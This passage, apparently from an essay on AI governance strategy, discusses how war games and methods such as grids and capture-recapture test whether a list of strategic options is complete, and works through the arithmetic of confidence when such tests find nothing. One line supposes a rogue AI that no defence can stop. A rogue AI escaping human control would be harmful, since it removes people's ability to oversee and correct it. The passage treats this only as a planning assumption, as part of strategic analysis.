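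These exercises have turned up situations that fall between the options on most lists, though they have not produced a new strategy that everyone now discusses. Teams that sabotage each other and keep building, as in MIRI's war games, are neither deterring each other nor racing freely. If each attack delays both sides by some months, the result is a violent and unreliable slowdown. An agreement that forms and then weakens also falls between "treaty" and "no treaty". A plan for either situation would have to cover how to use the time before the arrangement breaks down.

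Role-play can also miss options. A game that lasts a day leaves little time to work out an unfamiliar idea, and the organisers decide which moves succeed. If they believe that no defence can stop a rogue AI, players who invest in defence will lose, and participants may mistake the organisers' assumption for evidence about defence. Organisers could reduce this problem by having people who disagree about AI judge the same moves separately.

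### When every test finds nothing

Suppose somebody tried all four methods (a grid, a comparison of lists, capture-recapture and a look back), then ran some exercises, and found no further option. They could multiply the four methods' chances of missing an option only if the misses were independent. If so, and if each method misses an existing option half the time, all four miss it about 6% of the time. Someone who was 30% sure beforehand that no third option exists would then become about 87% sure.

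But the same people, with the same assumptions, would probably be applying every method. If they would miss 30% of possible options whatever method they used, the combined chance of a miss is about 34%, and their confidence should rise only to about 55%. More methods would hardly change these figures, but adding people from other fields might, if they can see options that the first group cannot.

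These tests can reveal gaps in a list, but no number of them can prove that it is complete. Finding a gap also doesn't show that anything useful fits into it. It took a few minutes with a grid to find the idea of a government that repairs other people's computers, but it would take years of trials to learn how many computers the government could reach, how many it would break, and whether other countries would tolerate the repairs. The ideas in the grid's other cells would also take far longer to test than to find. Determining whether a third option exists requires evidence about chips, governments and AI systems, which none of these methods provides.
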